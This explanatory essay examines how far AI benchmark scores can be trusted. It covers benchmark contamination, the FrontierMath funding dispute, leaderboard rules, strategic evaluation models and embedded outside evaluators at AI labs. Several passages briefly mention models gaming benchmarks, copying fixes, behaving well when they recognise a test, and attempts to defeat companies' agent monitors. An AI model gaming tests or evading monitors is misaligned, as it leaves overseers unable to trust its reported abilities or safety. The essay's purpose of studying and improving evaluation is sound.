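Readers can't tell whether a test measures the wrong ability unless they know which ability it was supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Nearly four in five came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but in about half of those cases experts disagree about what the defined term covers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

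When people disagree about what a benchmark is meant to measure, it is hard to check a score against anything outside the test. If a benchmark's creators say it measures "reasoning" and a high-scoring model then plans a project badly, they can reply that they meant logical deduction. Someone else can treat the same score as evidence about planning. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a related argument that only a well-specified task can become a faithful benchmark, and that many general-purpose language benchmarks don't meet this requirement.

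SWE-bench is easier to check against outside evidence than most benchmarks because its task, resolving reported issues, is specific enough for METR to ask maintainers whether the patches were good. The Erdős set needs even less interpretation, since it is meant to test whether AI can solve open mathematical problems and consists of such problems. The review by Bean and colleagues implies that for many vaguely defined benchmarks, nobody could say what outside evidence would confirm the scores, though it doesn't show that those scores are false.

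### Rankings, levels and rates of progress

Rankings are the best-supported conclusions to draw from benchmark scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, explains that if scores and ability are even loosely correlated, the model with the higher score is probably better, but judging how much better requires a much closer relationship. In the essay's example of a school test, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but nobody would say 50% better.

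A test by First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, illustrates the difference. In October, it gave five systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved none. Epoch had estimated in May that open-weight models were about four months behind on general benchmarks. The experts judged the Kimi system generally less capable than a leading model from December 2025, released at least half a year before Kimi K3.

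Benchmarks had therefore correctly put closed models ahead, but apparently understated their lead. This fits Epoch's suspicion that open-weight developers optimise more for benchmarks. But one model, or the harness around it, could also be unusually weak at research mathematics, and ten problems are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Rankings are less dependable when scores are close. In METR's sample, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models. Maintainers who care about readable code would have a good reason to prefer Claude Opus 4, even though the scores are nearly equal.

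There is much weaker evidence that absolute scores carry over to work outside the tests. A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that a system can finish 60% of the repairs a project needs. Scores can also understate what a system can do. Epoch AI notes that an OpenAI model settled one Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, but translating it into Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly to rebuild an earlier result that the Lean library lacked. A model that finds such a proof could still score zero on the Erdős set if its budget ran out before it finished the code. Benchmarks can err in either direction, depending on what the grader ignores and what it requires, so there is no general correction.

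Rates of progress are the hardest to establish, although many claims about AI depend on them. According to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The size of a point depends on the formula behind the index, so the apparent acceleration may partly reflect that formula. Under the standard curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but measure these improvements differently.

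The essay on measurement also suggests that the benchmarks changed in 2024, when researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where the new models were strongest. The essay estimates that these tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do. Adding them to the index could give more weight to the new models' strengths and make steady progress look faster. The essay calls this explanation consistent with the data but far from proven.

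METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task, but it has a similar problem. The horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, METR's time horizons rise in a fairly straight line, much like Epoch's index. The data don't determine which scale matches ability.

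Repeating an outside test avoids some of these difficulties, because the result is a count of finished work. OpenAI's entry solved two more of First Proof's ten problems in October than in the previous round, and its cost fell from $117 to $36. But each round uses new problems, so part of the gain could come from an easier set.

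## Which remedies work?

Using new problems protects First Proof from leaked answers but makes its rounds hard to compare. Most remedies for misleading scores similarly block some causes, leave others in place, and sometimes introduce drawbacks of their own.

### Keeping the questions secret

Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on its questions or on reworded copies, which filters mostly miss. Developers can still train on similar tasks, and everyone without access to the questions has to trust whoever holds them.

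That trust became an issue with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it under confidentiality agreements, and only 12 of the problems are public, according to Our World in Data. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that on 20 December, OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for its model o3, against a previous best of 2.0%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper that day acknowledged OpenAI's support. A LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then pointed out that many contributors had not known about that support.

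Epoch published the terms in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them. Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, although Epoch could have told contributors that an AI company was paying.

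Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called the lack of openness a mistake. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and OpenAI staff said they had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. The critics on LessWrong offered no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but several replied that a promise not to train was too narrow. A developer with the questions and answers can test dozens of small experimental models on them and keep whichever training method scores best. A rival that has to ask Epoch for a score gets much less help from the same test.

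The 50 held-back problems would reveal wholesale memorisation but not a modest advantage. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a drop of 10 points from the model's score on the other problems could be due to chance.

The questions are also hard to keep secret during testing. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's computers. Some companies offer a service that they say keeps no record of what customers send, but the evaluator has to trust them.

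Private tests are expensive to write. One commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, though that assumed about 1,000 problems. Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. OpenAI was able to find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they were in the public part of the benchmark.

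### Replacing the questions

An evaluator can instead publish the questions and keep writing new ones. LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models, updates its tasks every month from recent sources, according to *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A model whose training ended in May can't have memorised the answer to a question based on an article from June. But it could still look up the answer online during the test, or it could have trained on a similar older question.

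Someone has to keep paying for the new questions, and each edition may be easier or harder than the last. Comparing older and newer models fairly therefore requires running the older ones on the new edition, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn them.

Renewing a benchmark's questions doesn't stop developers from training for the format. If the June questions have the same structure as the May ones, a model that has practised on 100,000 similar questions keeps its advantage. Truong and colleagues argue that this gets worse when an evaluator keeps drawing from the same mix of tasks, because developers learn more from each edition about what the next will contain.

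Some researchers try to keep a test from saturating by making it harder as models improve. People write questions that the best current model gets wrong, developers train a new model on data that includes those questions, and the cycle repeats. But Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has proved that progress in these dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. This could happen, for example, if a new model learns to handle the latest failures but loses some of what it had learned from earlier ones.

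The method also makes rankings unfair. If the writers keep only questions that model A gets wrong, A will score zero on them. An equally good model B will get some of them right, because it makes slightly different mistakes.

### Telling developers less about their scores

Developers can fit a system to a test by submitting it repeatedly and using the scores, even when the questions are secret. Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule makes this harder by updating the public score only when a submission beats the best so far by a set margin.

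The Ladder leaderboard would probably have stopped the contestant who turned 1,000 coin-toss answer sheets into a score of about 57% on a test of 10,000 yes/no questions. Suppose the leaderboard shows 50% and changes only when a sheet beats that score by more than 2 points, or four standard deviations. A random sheet scores above 52% only about once in 30,000 tries, so there is a 97% chance that none of the 1,000 sheets changes the public score. The contestant then cannot tell the lucky sheets from the others.

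The rule also hides small but real improvements, which matters more on small tests. On a 500-item test, four standard deviations is 7 to 9 points for scores between 50% and 80%. With that margin, a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard would have hidden the whole six-point rise before OpenAI's audit. The organisers could choose a smaller margin, but more lucky submissions would then get through.

The Ladder only works if developers can't run the test themselves, so it wouldn't work for SWE-bench Verified, which anyone can run. It also protects against overfitting from repeated submissions, which turned out to be a small problem on large tests such as ImageNet and the big Kaggle competitions. It would be more useful where some companies can try many more versions than others, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena.

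### Who could prepare closed models equally?

Researchers have been able to give open models equal practice before a test because anyone can train those models further. The developers of closed models could provide the same practice, but they would be testing their own products and might choose training settings that favoured them.

A neutral evaluator could train each company's model on the same practice data through the company's fine-tuning service, if it offers one for that model. Otherwise, the evaluator's staff would have to do the training inside the company. Competing companies would have to agree on the data and the amount of computing, and preparing a model separately for each of 24 benchmarks would mean training 24 extra versions of it. The outside assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced by mid-November 2026 were about safety and did not include this kind of training.

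### Checking the tasks and the runs

None of these measures helps if the grader is wrong. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three developers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. Its later audit still found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems it had kept. Reviewing problems in advance evidently doesn't reveal everything that goes wrong when systems try to solve them.

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, it could also examine models' failed attempts. Engineers carried out 1,430 reviews, judging each problem before seeing what AI agents had found. The agents and engineers mostly agreed about what was wrong, but the agents found fewer than half as many problems with weak tests as the engineers did. Weak tests let bad solutions pass, so an audit that relied on the agents alone would have missed many of the faults that inflate scores. Engineers did not review the 445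 public problems that OpenAI's filter had not marked as suspicious, and these may contain further faults.

OpenAI thinks AI models have made this kind of checking much cheaper. It also wants experienced programmers to write problems for testing instead of converting old bug reports. Programmers wrote those reports for colleagues who could ask questions, and the accompanying tests to check one particular repair.

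Auditors should also try to cheat the software that runs a test. The Berkeley team in Buntz's report did this in April 2026 and scored highly on eight agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

Evaluators can find other problems, such as the copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro, by reading the record of what a model did. But there is usually too much for people to read. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wrote afterwards that the analysis his team got from AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Evaluators who find a loophole still have to close it and rerun the test.

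### Making the test unpredictable

A developer who knows which skills a test covers has a reason to neglect the others, even if every question stays secret. Truong and colleagues model this as a game in which an evaluator wants models to be good at everything society cares about but has tests for only some of it. The evaluator announces how it will score models, and the developer then trains the model it expects to score best.

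The experiments limit a developer's total skill by requiring the squares of its skill levels to add up to at most 1. Suppose four skills are equally important and the evaluator publishes tests for two of them. A developer that works only on those two can reach 0.71 in each, which gives it a published score of 0.71 but an average of 0.35 across all four skills. Spreading its effort evenly would give 0.5 in every skill, which is better for society but lowers the published score to 0.5.

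Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can reliably prevent this if it leaves out something that matters. They recommend that the evaluator keep its set of tests secret and draw tasks from it at random. A developer that thinks all four skills are equally likely to come up does best to train them all evenly, even though the evaluator has no tests for two of them.

In that case, the rule works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. A developer who guessed correctly would go back to training two skills. For a single random task, Truong and colleagues prove that

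shortfall ≤ 4 × B × TV(μ, π)

The shortfall is how much worse the developer's model is for society than the best possible one, and B is the largest possible difference between two models on one task. TV measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test (π) are from what matters to society (μ), on a scale from 0 to 1. TV is 0 if the developer expects all four skills equally and 0.5 if the developer is sure that only two will come up.

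A single task gives a very noisy score, but using more tasks tells developers more about the test. When the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds from a universe of N possible tasks, the bound on the shortfall becomes

4 × B × kt / (kt + N)

If each round draws 8 tasks from 400 possible ones, the bound reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. Drawing one task per round would delay this to round 400, but the standard error of each score would be almost three times as large.

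Truong and colleagues propose continually correcting the mix of tasks, using user reports and reviews of what the tests leave out. They simulated this with skill profiles derived from 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro. Without corrections, the shortfall kept growing as developers learned what to expect, but with corrections it rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was publishing every task and rarely updating the set, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

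They also derive a rule of thumb for the number of tasks to draw:

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, and ρ is the share of the task mix that the evaluator corrects each round. With 400 tasks and σ at 0.5, the recommended number of tasks per round is about 3 if the evaluator corrects a tenth of the mix, and about 5 if it corrects a fifth. These numbers depend on treating noise and specialisation as equally harmful, which a real evaluator might not do.

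The developers in this study were simulated, and nobody can easily measure what real developers believe about a test. New tasks may also arrive too slowly. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year. The public also can't check whether the evaluator chose an undisclosed test fairly, which was a problem with FrontierMath too.

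### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The company that produces a score holds much of the information needed to interpret it, such as what the model trained on and how many versions the company tried. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders have no reliable way to check whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are true. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

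Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

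Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs approval to publish its review. Accenture, the first company that Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

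Earlier reviews show that an invited evaluator can still disagree with its host. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report's staff survey was too small and badly framed. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

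On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had shared benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but said the details would help other companies speed up. The project began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, but it shows the main weakness of the approach, which is that readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement when they can't see the evidence.

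OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and training data. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

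These terms fall short of Altman's pledge, as thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to.

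Staff may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

Even limited access has produced findings that a public benchmark could not have. METR's *Updates* list two projects in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Both projects found new vulnerabilities.

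### Watching models at work

A company can also let a small group use a model and record what goes wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with a model trained for very long tasks. Limited use within the company revealed kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests, the sort of correction Truong and colleagues recommend.

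Judging models by how they perform in real use removes the doubt about whether a test resembles the work. But failures can do damage before anyone has measured them, and people record only those they notice. Real use is also a poor way to rank models, because a company that gives its hardest jobs to its best model may record more failures for that model than for a weaker one.

### Ranking models and deciding what is safe

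| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost | Main weakness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on the test's own questions | Outsiders can't check the questions | OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's solutions |
| Renewed questions | Memorised answers | Constant new work, and editions that are hard to compare | Developers can still train for the format |
| Questions that get harder | Saturation | Unfair to the model that the writers aimed at | Progress can stall after a few rounds |
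| Ladder rule | Fitting a test by trial and error | Hides small real gains | No use if developers have the test |
| Equal preparation | Advantages from unequal practice | Extra training for every model and test | Nobody has done it for the leading closed models |
| Task audits | Scores distorted by faulty graders | Thousands of expert reviews | Checks before release missed many faults |
| Reading transcripts | Undetected cheating | Far more text than people can read | AI readers make mistakes |
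| Random draws from a corrected, undisclosed set | Neglect of untested skills | Noisier scores and less public scrutiny | Tried only in simulations |
| Evaluators inside companies | Hidden training data and selective reporting | Evaluators depend on the company for access | Heavy redactions and narrow terms |
| Measurement in use | Relying on tests that don't resemble the work | Failures can do damage first | People miss some failures |

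The evidence favours ranking models on new, private questions that a neutral referee audits and runs in the same harness for every model. The best precedent is Kaggle, where private scores stayed close to public ones on large tests. The referee should have enough questions to separate close competitors, or report a tie, and should read the transcripts of any surprising winner. Researchers who want to compare training methods, not just products, also need to prepare every model equally for the test.

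Safety decisions need different evidence. Most of these remedies correct inflated scores, but the more dangerous error for these decisions is a result that is too reassuring. Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a model from seeming unable to do something harmful because the test harness was poor, or from behaving well because it recognised the test.

Sample size is a further problem. If a model does nothing wrong in 300 independent test runs, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Over a million similar tasks, that would mean up to 10,000 incidents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about any setting other than the one tested.

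A high score on a test of a dangerous ability is a good reason for caution, even if it might be inflated, but a low score is not enough to declare a model safe. It is better to let evaluators examine training records and transcripts and publish their conclusions, and then to limit and closely monitor the model's use before releasing it widely. The evidence for this approach is a handful of reviews and one company's account of its own model, much less than the evidence for private test sets. Nobody has yet compared the safety records of companies that admit such evaluators and companies that don't.
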